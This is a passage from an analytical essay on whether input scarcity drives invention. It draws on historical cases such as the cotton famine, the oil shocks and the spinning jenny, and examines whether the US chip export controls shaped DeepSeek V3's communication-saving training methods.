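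If value grows as x^a, each extra unit of compute adds less value than the one before, but each doubling adds more than the previous doubling. This would be true if better models kept opening up larger uses, such as whole jobs that earlier models could not do. The large laboratory then gains most from a better algorithm.

The third shape has a ceiling. Each doubling closes part of the remaining gap, so a laboratory already close to the ceiling has little left to gain. A market would have this shape if nearly everybody already had a chatbot good enough for what they want. Any test scored as a percentage also has this shape, since no model can score above 100%. But the last few per cent of tasks might be worth more money than all the others, so a laboratory's revenue could have no ceiling even though its scores do.

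Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, published soon after R1, argues that more efficient methods will probably increase spending on compute, because AI could go on to automate a large share of human work. If AI were close to the limit of its usefulness, greater efficiency would reduce spending instead. The essay also gives a precedent for demand levelling off. Computing infrastructure rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 and then declined, possibly because consumers already had most of the devices they could use.

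So far, AI has looked more like computing before 2000. Epoch AI found that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Better algorithms therefore don't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that they caused the increase. Investors might have spent more anyway because they expected AI to become more valuable.

In the simple model, a laboratory that can buy compute freely adds more until the last unit is just worth its price. A better algorithm leads it to buy more only if the algorithm raises the marginal product of compute, meaning that f′(x) + x f″(x) is positive. Scarcity discourages the search for better algorithms under the same condition.

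Some investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected good models to need fewer chips. The scarcity thesis also needs more efficient AI to reduce demand for chips. Other people replied that cheaper AI would increase that demand. Anyone who believes both that scarcity encourages efficiency and that efficiency increases demand for chips has to appeal to something outside the economic model, such as carelessness in rich laboratories.

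The sign can also change as a shortage gets worse. Acemoglu's 2010 article covers a case like this one, in which technology multiplies the productivity of one input and a second input is fixed. Suppose the first input is compute, the second is researchers, and doubling both would double output. Acemoglu's condition then implies that better algorithms lower the marginal product of compute only when compute's share of the two inputs' combined income is below 1 − σ. That share must be below half if σ is 0.5, and the condition never holds if σ is 1 or more.

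When σ is below 1, compute's share rises as compute becomes scarcer. A well-supplied laboratory may start with a share below the threshold, so a mild shortage encourages it to improve its algorithms. A severe shortage can push the share above the threshold, where losing more chips discourages that work because even an excellent algorithm has little compute to make more productive.

### Large budgets and rationed chips

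Under the market-size effect, a method that saves compute is worth more to a laboratory that spends more on compute. A method that halves the compute needed for the same work saves $50 million for a laboratory that spends $100 million on compute, and $5 billion for one that spends $10 billion. If the method costs $60 million to develop, only the larger laboratory can recover the cost from its own savings. The smaller one would do better to wait and copy the method if the larger one publishes it.

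This calculation values compute at its market price, which makes sense for a firm that can buy as much as it likes. Salter's objection has the same limitation. The economist William Fellner, whom Rosenberg quotes, restricted a similar claim to markets with "no factor rationing to individual firms". Export controls are a form of rationing. A firm that can't buy more chips has to stop while another chip would still be worth more to it than the market price:

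value of one more chip-hour = p + λ

Here p is the market price of an hour, and λ is the extra amount the firm would pay to be allowed one more. The firm values that hour at p + λ, which economists call the shadow price.

At $2 an hour, the smaller laboratory's $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours. A method that halves its needs frees 25 million of them, worth $50 million at the market price. If the laboratory can't buy more and each extra hour would bring in $6, the freed hours are worth up to $150 million. The total would probably be somewhat less, because the laboratory would use the first freed hours for its most valuable work. Even so, a $60 million project to develop the method, which would have lost money at the market price, might now be clearly profitable. The laboratory would also prefer this method to one that saved $100 million in salaries, so it would no longer be indifferent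 to which input it saved.

Rationing would have to raise the shadow price a lot to offset a large difference in size. For the smaller laboratory to gain $5 billion from the same method, each freed hour would have to be worth $200, a hundred times the market price. To match a rival with ten times its compute, it would need each freed hour to be worth $20.

How much scarcity raises the shadow price depends on the shape of f. Suppose two laboratories are equally efficient, but one has a hundredth of the other's compute. If f is logarithmic, an extra chip is worth a hundred times as much to the smaller laboratory, and the two have the same incentive to find savings. If f is x^0.5, the chip is worth only ten times as much, and the larger laboratory has the stronger incentive. If f is −1/x, it is worth ten thousand times as much, and the smaller laboratory has the stronger incentive. Because f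 already includes the shadow price, adding it to the earlier calculation as a further advantage would count it twice.

Liang's remark that chip bans, not money, were the problem suggests that DeepSeek valued extra chips above their market price, though not by how much. Other sources of supply would have limited the difference. For instance, if DeepSeek could rent chips abroad or buy them from resellers at three times the normal price, an extra chip would not have been worth much more than that to the company.

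When Chinese companies could still buy the H800, the controls also limited communication between chips more tightly than arithmetic. This gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to reduce communication than to reduce arithmetic. That would favour software for moving data efficiently, but not necessarily every method that reduced the cost of AI.

Acemoglu found that a shortage of labour can speed up technology in some industries and hold it back in others. The same could happen inside one laboratory. Slow links might encourage engineers to write better communication software, while a shortage of chips discouraged them from developing methods that help only in very large training runs. Economists have no general rule for whether scarcity encourages or prevents invention, but they can work out the direction of each effect once they know how easily the inputs replace each other and how value grows with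 compute.

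## Shortages in history and what was invented under them

Several past shortages have ended, so historians can see what an industry was working on before the shortage, what it invented during it, and what happened afterwards. This helps them judge whether the shortage created an idea, brought it forward or redirected effort.

### Cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 cotton textiles were Britain's largest manufacturing industry, and all the raw cotton came from abroad. The southern United States supplied 77% of it and India 17%, with about 3% each from Brazil and Egypt. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. The mills turned mainly to India, whose share of imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862.

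Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the Indian fibres short. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight, and packers pressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage. Most of the trouble therefore came in the first stages, when workers removed the seeds, opened up the compressed fibre and cleaned it.

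To find out whether inventors responded, Hanlon studied British patents from 1855 to 1876 for 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three types dealt with the particular difficulties of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and beating the cotton, and devices that removed dirt during carding (combing the fibres into a loose strand). These three accounted for 4–6% of the patents before the war. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to those for the other 19, which did not increase.

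The group had only three types, so the jump might have been luck. Hanlon therefore repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, and almost none showed so large a rise. The more valuable patents, those whose owners paid to renew them after three years, also became more common, but the evidence for this is a little weaker because the most cautious statistical test could not rule out chance.

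The order of the patents also makes sense, because carding machines were easier to improve than gins. Carding patents rose first, patents for opening and beating machines peaked in 1862–63, and gin patents peaked in 1863–64. Mills could often improve a carding machine by changing a part, and Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker in Bolton, took wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 of them. A better gin was often a new machine. British firms also had little experience with gins, because cotton was ginned where it grew. Dobson & Barlow made none before the war and then went through four designs in four years.

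The new machines seem to have reduced the waste from Indian cotton. Between 1860 and 1862, Indian cotton rose from 7% to 59% of what British mills used, and the mills wasted much more of their raw material. If the switch to Indian cotton explains all the extra waste, mills were losing 22% of the weight of Indian cotton and 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–68, Hanlon estimated, the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%, a reduction of 19–30%. The loss on other cotton hardly changed. The estimate is rough, and some of the reduction may have come from workers getting used to Indian cotton.

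Prices provide another check. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton during the war, but the quantities were too small to interest inventors. Their prices relative to American cotton fell and stayed low, except that the Egyptian price rose after poor harvests. The relative price of Indian cotton also fell at first, but it began to recover in October 1862 and was back at its pre-war level in 1863. It stayed there or higher until the mid-1870s, even though Indian cotton remained plentiful. The most likely reason is that better machines had made Indian cotton more useful to the mills.

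When American cotton was scarce, inventors in Lancashire mostly made the substitute, Indian cotton, easier to use. People who credit scarcity with invention often mean instead that users learn to get by with less of the scarce input. The market-size effect would explain the focus on Indian cotton if the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons was above 1. An earlier estimate put it at 1.96, though Hanlon considered such estimates unreliable. In AI, the equivalent would be software that gets good performance from a weaker chip that is still on sale, rather than a method that needs less computation on any chip.

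The shortage clearly redirected invention. It probably also made the machines appear some years earlier, since India already supplied a sixth of Britain's cotton in 1860 and few inventors had taken an interest in it. There is less evidence that the shortage led to wholly new ideas. One of Dobson & Barlow's four designs was the Macarthy gin, a type patented in America in 1840. Hanlon also acknowledged that firms may simply have learned by making unfamiliar machines, without inventors responding to incentives as the theory describes, though the shortage would still have started that process.

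Inventors also had reason to think the change would last. Many people in Britain doubted that the American South could grow as much cotton without slavery, and in August 1862 *The Economist* warned that its crop might be smaller and costlier "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". A firm has much less reason to design a new machine if everyone expects the shortage to end within months.

None of this spared Lancashire the depression. Hanlon suggested that the main beneficiaries may have been mills in Japan, China, continental Europe and India, which depended more on Indian cotton and bought their machines from Britain.

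### Energy after the oil shocks

Oil prices jumped in the 1970s, when disruptions in the Middle East cut supplies. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, estimated how American energy-saving technology changed as a result. They assumed that the economy combines fossil fuel with a bundle of capital and labour, and worked out what level of technology would account for each year's output and fuel use:

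A_e = (q / e) × (s / γ)^(ε / (ε − 1))

Here q is output, e is the quantity of fossil fuel, s is the share of output spent on it, and γ is a constant. Hassler and colleagues set ε, the short-run elasticity of substitution between fuel and the bundle, to 0.02 because spending on fuel rises and falls almost exactly with its price, which suggests that users can't easily cut back. The exponent is then about −0.02, so the second factor barely changes, and the measure is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil fuel.

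By this measure, energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, or about 2% in total. From 1973 to 2009 it improved by 2.54% a year, enough to multiply efficiency by about two and a half.

Because this measure is so close to output per unit of fuel, it also reflects changes that have little to do with invention. A country that moves from making steel to selling insurance will appear to have better technology, and so will one that replaces coal with nuclear power. Hassler and colleagues found a similar though smaller break within manufacturing, so the growth of services can't fully explain it. The figures also can't be used to distinguish new techniques from the spread of old ones.

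Matt Clancy noted in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, an essay on innovation research, that the gains built up slowly and that much of the improvement came well after energy prices had fallen again. The oil shocks may have started research that took decades to produce results, but a longer delay also leaves more time for other causes to have contributed.

The same calculation also suggests that progress in saving capital and labour slowed as energy saving took off. Hassler and colleagues read this as a sign that research shifted towards saving energy and away from saving capital and labour. Their model assumes this trade-off, because it fixes the total amount of research, but it does not assume that the two measured series moved in opposite directions. Clancy thought the pattern supported the idea but warned that it amounts to only three data points.

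If this reading is right, the oil shocks redirected research and may have slowed progress elsewhere. A laboratory short of chips could face the same trade-off. Outsiders could easily see the savings in computing in its published models, but not the work its researchers had no time to do.

### Aircraft plants in the Second World War

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 military aircraft for the war. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American plants built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

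Here the bottleneck was the plants' own capacity rather than a cut in supplies, because orders grew faster than factories and workforces could. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used monthly records from 61 plants to study how they coped. Simply comparing plants with more and fewer orders would be misleading, because the government favored plants it expected to perform well. Ilzetzki therefore relied on changes in demand for whole classes of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. These changes depended mostly on the course of the war, so the output of all other bomber plants indicates how much demand a given bomber plant faced, regardless of how well it was managed.

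In the average plant, each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a per cent. Plants already close to capacity at the start of the war responded most strongly. Their productivity grew 60–100% more than that of other plants in the year after a rise in demand.

These plants made large changes, but few of the methods were new. They had built aircraft almost by hand, and they moved to production lines with standardised parts. They also passed more work to smaller feeder plants, whose share of the hours needed to build an aircraft typically rose from 10% to 30%. Other industries had long used production lines and subcontractors, and the officials who pressed aircraft firms to subcontract often came from the car industry. Some executives thought subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth, so it may have raised output more than productivity. Managers also tried bonuses,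 nurses' visits and childcare to keep workers and reduce absence.

The pressure therefore mainly led plants to adopt known methods sooner. It may also have led to new ones. Ilzetzki found that among plants that started the war close to capacity, those that built more aircraft obtained more patents in the following decade, but found no such pattern among the other plants. This is only a correlation, and patents may reflect a firm's general strength.

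Of these cases, the aircraft plants best support the view that abundance makes firms complacent. Managers knew about subcontracting but disliked it, and they adopted it when they ran out of room. They also had a customer that wanted every aircraft they could build and usually covered their costs, which made reorganising a factory much less risky.

The rest of American manufacturing did worse than the aircraft plants. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that productivity across the sector fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, a total of about a fifth. The whole sector was under wartime pressure, so the aircraft plants can't be taken as typical of how manufacturers respond to it.

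### The spinning jenny and the price of labour

A spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a weaver in Lancashire, built the spinning jenny, which turned a row of spindles from a single wheel. Early jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard. The machine spread quickly in Britain but very slowly in France.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argued that labour was the scarce input. By the eighteenth century, wages relative to the cost of equipment were up to two and a half times as high in England as in France. A spinning jenny saved labour but cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling. Allen calculated that buying a jenny would pay in Britain but not in France or India, so it was worth spending years developing one only in Britain.

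The calculation depends on what the spinner does with the time she saves. Suppose she spins for 100 days a year and the jenny triples what she can make in a day. If she keeps making the same amount of yarn, she saves about 67 days. At the English wage of 6.25 pence a day, that is worth 417 pence a year. Upkeep costs 84 pence, which leaves 333 pence a year. The machine costs 840 pence and lasts ten years, so the rate of return is 38%. In France it is 2.5%, well below the 15% that Allen thought people could earn on other investments.

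Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that nobody would buy a jenny and leave it idle two-thirds of the time. They kept Allen's prices but assumed the spinner would still work 100 days and make three times as much yarn.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
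| Yearly return if she makes the same amount of yarn | 38% | 2.5% |
| Yearly return if she works the same number of days | 139% | 54% |

On the second assumption, the jenny would have been very profitable in both countries, so the price of labour can't explain why the French were slow to adopt it. Allen (2011) replied to these critics in *The Spinning Jenny* by restating the comparison in terms of cost, arguing that spinning 100 pounds of cotton a year was cheaper with a jenny than with a wheel in England but more expensive in France.

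Allen's figures apply to a household with a fixed amount of cotton to spin, while the critics' figures apply to one that can sell all the yarn it makes. The critics' case seems closer to what happened, since Gragnolati and colleagues quoted Allen himself as saying that producers bought jennies to increase output and earnings. Even on the critics' figures, however, the return was more than two and a half times as high in England, so an English inventor may still have had the stronger incentive.

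In *Losing the thread*, Humphries and Schneider question whether spinners' labour was expensive. They report that spinners earned little even compared with other women workers, and that neither their wages nor their piece rates changed in a way that could explain the invention of the spinning jenny. Allen has replied that they rely too much on data from part-time and low-quality workers. If Humphries and Schneider are right, spinners' labour was not scarce when the jenny appeared, even though the jenny is one of the most famous inventions attributed to scarcity.

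Even on Allen's account, high wages did not produce the idea of spinning by machine. Many people had already thought of it, and one historian claims to have found such machines at work in Norwich early in the century. Hargreaves needed several years and a backer's money to get the parts to work together. High wages could have made that development worth paying for. If so, they sped up the invention, or at most were necessary for a practical machine to appear in that period.

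### The chip ban of 2015 and the Sunway TaihuLight

The closest precedent for the chip controls on DeepSeek comes from supercomputing. In April 2015 the United States blocked the sale of high-end processors, including Intel's Xeon Phi, to several Chinese supercomputing centres. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, ran on Intel chips, and many people expected it to receive newer ones. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using Chinese processors. It reached 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion operations a second, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2.

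China was developing its own line of chips well before the ban. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, traced the TaihuLight chip to the Sunway BlueLight, a 2011 computer. BlueLight used a 16-core processor from the same ShenWei line, which was already in its third generation. The same organisation spent the next five years developing TaihuLight's 260-core processor.

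The builders' own account, *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), agrees. It describes the machine as BlueLight's successor and credits a state research programme that had also supported earlier Chinese supercomputers. The team had begun developing software on a pilot system around the middle of 2015. The processor technology was also announced at a conference that year, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). Engineers could hardly have designed a new processor and built a pilot system in the few months after the ban.

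Feldman thought the ban probably made no difference to TaihuLight's timetable. It probably did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade, which would have used the new Intel chips to reach about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight began work. That delay was the ban's clearest effect by June 2016. Feldman also wrote that the ban led China to put more effort into making such chips at home. That effort could have mattered later, but it can't explain TaihuLight's chip, which already existed. China may have paid for the ShenWei line partly because it feared a future ban, in which case the expected shortage had more effect than the actual one.

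TaihuLight also had a memory bottleneck. Each processor could perform about 3 trillion operations a second but could exchange only 136.5 billion bytes a second with its memory, so it had to wait for data unless the program performed about 22 operations for every byte moved. When Fu and colleagues adapted a climate model to the machine, much of their work went into reducing the program's memory use. They would have had less reason to do this on a chip with faster memory, so the bottleneck did redirect their effort. But it came from the processor's design, not from the American ban.

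### The shortages that nobody remembers

People remember these cases because inventions followed them. Suppose that 100 industries run short of an input and ten of them produce a notable invention within five years, but so do ten out of 100 similar industries with no shortage. Then the shortages made no difference, yet a writer looking for inventions that followed shortages will find ten examples. Few people write about the other 90 industries, where firms paid more, produced less or closed.

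Hanlon's data also include an earlier shortage in the same industry. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the supply of Indian cotton fell from 680,500 bales to 361,000 within a year, and its relative price rose. Unusually few machines suited to Indian cotton were patented in this period, and Hanlon suggested that the disruption might be the reason. Inventors may have seen little point in improving machines for a material that mills could not get. A few years later, a shortage of American cotton led to more patents for the same types of machine.

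Comparisons within a case partly solve this problem. Hanlon compared machines that suited Indian cotton with those that did not, and Ilzetzki compared plants under more and less pressure, so neither study relies only on the successes. But historians still tend to choose episodes where they already know something interesting happened. Good studies of such episodes can show that shortages sometimes encourage invention, but not how often.

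### Need and existing knowledge

A shortage can make people want an invention without making it possible. Clancy revised the proverb to "Necessity and knowledge are the parents of invention." In a crisis, people have to use what they already know because they can't wait for basic research. Successful Covid-19 vaccines appeared in record time, but they drew on decades of earlier research. Most of the new clinical trials during the pandemic tested existing drugs against the new disease, and most of those drugs failed. The physics behind radar and the atomic bomb was also older than the war that led governments to fund them.

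If engineers find a solution to a shortage within a year or two, they probably had most of the pieces already. Others could have put the same pieces together, so the shortage is less likely to have been essential in the long run.

People can leave a useful idea unused for a long time if they have no strong reason to adopt it. The Macarthy gin was more than 20 years old when Dobson & Barlow began selling it. While American cotton was plentiful, British firms had little reason to make gins for Indian cotton. AI laboratories were in a different position in 2022 because compute was expensive for all of them.

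## DeepSeek methods built around restricted chips

Every AI laboratory had a reason to save compute in 2022, but Nvidia made the H800 only for China. If scarcity was essential to developing any of DeepSeek's methods, the best candidates are those that dealt with limits the H800 had and the H100 did not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes several of these methods. DeepSeek's engineers, including Liang, explained more of their reasoning in a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

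### What the H800 lacked

Chips in a training cluster exchange data over two kinds of link. Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight chips inside a server. Data travels between servers through network cards and a slower network, which in DeepSeek's case was InfiniBand.

To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut NVLink from 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. These totals count both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server, and Zhao and colleagues put the practical figure at about 160. To compensate, DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip, each able to send 50 gigabytes a second. An H100 with the same card would send data between servers no faster, because Nvidia slowed only the links within each server.

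Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for very accurate calculations. This hardly mattered for V3, because its training relied on shorter numbers. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* presumed that the version DeepSeek used was otherwise the same as the H100.

### Why a mixture of experts needs fast links

A typical layer of V3 contains 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. A component called the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. The experts take up too much memory for one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers, with four on each chip. A token then goes through five steps, which *Fine-grained Computation-Communication Overlap via Tile-level Signaling and Scheduling for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out for models of this kind:

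1. The chip that holds the token scores the experts and picks the best ones.
2. It sends the token to the chips that hold those experts.
3. The experts do their calculations.
4. Their chips send the results back.
5. The original chip adds the results together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

Most tokens have to be sent to another chip to reach an expert. If every expert is equally likely to be chosen, the chance that a token's chosen expert is on another chip is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of chips, as in the model used in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). For V3's 64 chips, that chance is 98%, and the chance that the expert is in another server is 87.5%.

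V3 moves a lot of data for each token, which it represents as a list of about 7,000 numbers. DeepSeek used one byte per number to send the list to an expert and two to send it back, so using eight experts means moving about 170 kilobytes per token in every such layer, before any savings. Yet each token needs little calculation, because it uses only a few experts. DeepSeek estimated that communication would take about as long as calculation, so chips that waited for the data would have been idle about half the time. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) similarly reports that unoptimised communication takes up to 60% of training time in models like V3.

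### Sending each token to at most four servers

DeepSeek limited V3's router to four servers per token. Without that limit, a token's eight experts could sit in eight different servers, and its chip would have to send up to eight copies over InfiniBand. The limit at least halves the sending time in that worst case. To choose the servers, the router adds up the two highest expert scores in each one and keeps the four servers with the highest totals. It then picks the best eight experts within those four.

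The chip sends only one copy of the token to each chosen server, even if several of the chosen experts are there. The chip in the same position on that server receives the copy and forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold those experts.

Eight experts picked at random would be spread across about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so a limit of four servers cuts the traffic by about a quarter. But the router sometimes has to skip an expert that scored higher than one it uses.

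This method mainly saves traffic on InfiniBand, which the export rule had not slowed, although it is often taken as a response to the H800. The H800's NVLink can forward 3.2 copies of a token in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token, spread over four servers, without increasing communication time. It used only eight, so NVLink had capacity to spare. With H100s and the same network cards, InfiniBand would still have been the bottleneck.

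The H800 may have influenced the exact number of servers DeepSeek chose. At the same fraction of its official speed, an H100's NVLink could forward about seven copies in that time. DeepSeek could then have used the method more aggressively, limiting each token to two servers with four experts in each. The H800 could not have forwarded copies to four experts per server without delay.

### Calculating while the data travels

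DeepSeek also designed a schedule called DualPipe, which has chips work on one batch of text while data for another moves between them.

V3's layers are split into a pipeline of 16 stages, each on its own group of chips. In training, a small batch of text passes forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. With an ordinary schedule, the chips in later stages sit idle until the first batch reaches them, and similar gaps occur at the end.

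DualPipe feeds batches into both ends of the pipeline, so a chip often has one batch moving forward and another moving backward. DeepSeek divided the work on each batch into four steps: attention (in which tokens draw on other tokens), sending tokens out, expert calculations, and bringing results back. While one batch's tokens are travelling, the chip calculates for the other batch. With this method, each chip has to hold parameters for two stages instead of one.

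The V3 report gives formulas for the idle time under DualPipe and two earlier schedules. Let P be the number of stages, F the time for a forward step, B the time for a backward step, W the part of B spent on parameter adjustments, and D the time for a forward and a backward step that overlap. The last two columns use invented times, with calculation taking 1 unit forward and 2 backward, and W = 1. In the final column, communication adds 1 unit to each step unless it overlaps with calculation.

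| Schedule | Idle time | Without communication | With heavy communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1F1B) | (P − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 75 |
| ZeroBubble (ZB1P) | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 45 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(D + B − 3W) | 14 | 21 |

DeepSeek said DualPipe is more efficient even without heavy communication. In this example, it is much better than the standard schedule but barely better than ZeroBubble, which other researchers published in 2023. DualPipe's main advantage appears when communication is slow. In DeepSeek's measurements on 2,048 H800s, gaps in the pipeline took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

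### Twenty units for communication

Overlapping communication with computation requires part of the chip to move data while the rest calculates. An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for communication during training. These units sent tokens over InfiniBand, passed arriving tokens on to NVLink, and added up results on the way back.

Programmers usually write software for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. PTX is a language closer to the instructions the chip carries out. DeepSeek used custom PTX instructions in its communication software and tuned the size of the chunks of data it sent. This reduced the software's use of a fast memory that all the units share, so the 20 units interfered less with the other 112.

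A simple calculation suggests that reserving 20 of the chip's 132 units for communication was worthwhile. Calculation takes about 18% longer on the remaining 112. Suppose that calculation would take 100 hours on the whole chip and communication another 100. Doing one after the other would take 200 hours. If the 20 reserved units can handle all the communication while the others calculate, the job takes about 118 hours.

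By the same calculation, reserving the units would also make sense on an H100. Even if all the data travelled over NVLink, which is 2.25 times as fast on the H100, communication would take 44 hours. The job would then take 144 hours without overlap, well above the 118 hours it takes with the units reserved. Reserving them would stop being worthwhile only if communication took less than 18 hours, which would require links more than five times as fast as the H800's.

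### Would DeepSeek have done this with H100s?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known argument that DeepSeek would not have designed V3 this way without the chip restrictions. In January 2025 he wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions for the model "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s the company would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations for slow links between chips. He called the reserved units and the PTX programming "an insane level of optimization".

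Thompson described the H800's weakness as a lack of memory bandwidth, which normally means the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Nvidia reduced this on a plug-in version of the H800, by 39% according to The Next Platform, but DeepSeek used the other version. Thompson's argument doesn't depend on memory bandwidth, since slow links between chips could have had the same effect on DeepSeek's decisions.

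DeepSeek's engineers support him on two matters. The first is tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single matrix multiplication across several chips. The chips have to exchange partial results in every layer, and Zhao and colleagues wrote that they avoided the technique in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow. They then had to fit the model into memory in other ways, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. The slower links clearly changed what DeepSeek did. Even so, Nvidia advises against splitting experts this way on its unrestricted chips too, because each expert's calculations are already small and splitting them makes them less efficient. The H800 therefore probably affected the rest of V3's layers more than the experts.

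The engineers also confirm that they wanted a larger cluster. Their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is direct evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back, but it does not show which methods the company would have used with more chips.

A larger cluster of H100s might have needed much the same methods. When a developer spreads a model's experts over more chips, the data each chip sends levels off, but more of it has to leave the server. Nvidia notes that links between servers are about ten times slower than those inside them. Buying H100s would have sped up the links inside each server, but not the links between servers.

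The same limit applies when the model answers users. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could write if communication were the only constraint. They assumed 32 tokens on each chip, nine experts per token (including the shared one) and InfiniBand cards that send 50 gigabytes a second:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 gigabytes a second ≈ 121 microseconds

Each of V3's 61 layers needs twice that time because two batches take turns, which limits the model to about 67 tokens a second for each user. NVLink's speed doesn't affect this limit, so it would be the same for H100s with the same network cards. Nvidia's newer GB200 system joins 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, which would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens a second.

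Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek also had some H100s. They said it kept its chips in several places, so it may not have had enough H100s in one place to train V3.

### Earlier versions of the same ideas

Other researchers had worked on slow communication in mixtures of experts before V3, some of them before the export controls. *MoESys* (May 2022) proposed collecting data over the fast links inside a server before sending it between servers. V3 uses the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. *TA-MoE* (2023) adjusted the router during training to send less data over slow connections. It encourages tokens to stay nearby, whereas V3 sets a fixed limit. DeepSeek's own V2 had already limited how many devices each token could reach.

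Earlier systems had also overlapped communication with computation. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), published five months before V3, lists four that carried out expert calculations while tokens were travelling. *Lancet*, published in April 2024, eight months before V3, reports that communication could take up to 3.36 times as long as the expert calculations, so most of it could not be hidden this way. Its method therefore overlapped communication with other work as well, including the calculation of adjustments to the parameters, which is close to what DualPipe does.

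DeepSeek took these ideas further by combining them in one system, hiding nearly all the communication, and making this work at V3's scale. But the earlier work shows that researchers were already trying to solve the problem for reasons that did not depend on the H800. Thompson's claim fits the details of DeepSeek's software much better than the general methods.

### What DeepSeek kept in V4

DeepSeek's later models offer another test, because a laboratory is likely to drop a workaround it no longer needs. In its report on V4, DeepSeek (2026) said it had removed the limit on how many servers a token can reach and, to keep training efficient, had redesigned how it divides the model among chips.

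This suggests that DeepSeek had set the limit because communication was slow, and that it did little for the model's quality. The limit may also have become less useful, because V4 sends each token to six of these experts instead of eight, which by itself cuts the traffic by a quarter. If DeepSeek still spread the experts over eight servers, six chosen at random would sit on about 4.4 servers on average, so a limit of four would save very little. Dropping the limit therefore does not prove that DeepSeek had obtained faster links.

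DeepSeek kept DualPipe, adjusting it for V4's new design, and developed a finer form of overlap inside each layer. The software divides the experts into small groups, which DeepSeek calls waves. Each wave's experts start calculating as soon as their tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens are still in transit and the previous wave's results are being sent back. In ordinary use, the software ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without this feature, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

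The V4 report also works out how fast a link needs to be. Each time a token visits an expert in V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, the chip performs 6hd operations and the system moves 3h bytes. Here h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the internal width of the expert, which is 3,072. Communication can stay completely hidden if

C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

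where C is the chip's calculating speed and B is the speed of the link. Past that point, DeepSeek argued, faster links bring diminishing returns.

Applying this formula to the older chips helps show how much the export rule mattered. According to Stratechery's figures, an H800 can perform at most about 1,940 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Calculation it can keep up with |
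|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand card | 50 GB/s | 307 trillion operations a second |
| H800's NVLink | 200 GB/s | 1,229 trillion |
| H100's NVLink | 450 GB/s | 2,765 trillion |

V3's chips averaged 432 trillion operations a second in training, which the H800's NVLink could easily have kept up with. InfiniBand is the only link in the table too slow for that, and it would have been just as slow with H100s. Chips rarely run at full speed, but if V3's had, and all the experts had been in one server, the cut in NVLink speed could have mattered a good deal, because the H100's NVLink is fast enough for full speed and the H800's is not.

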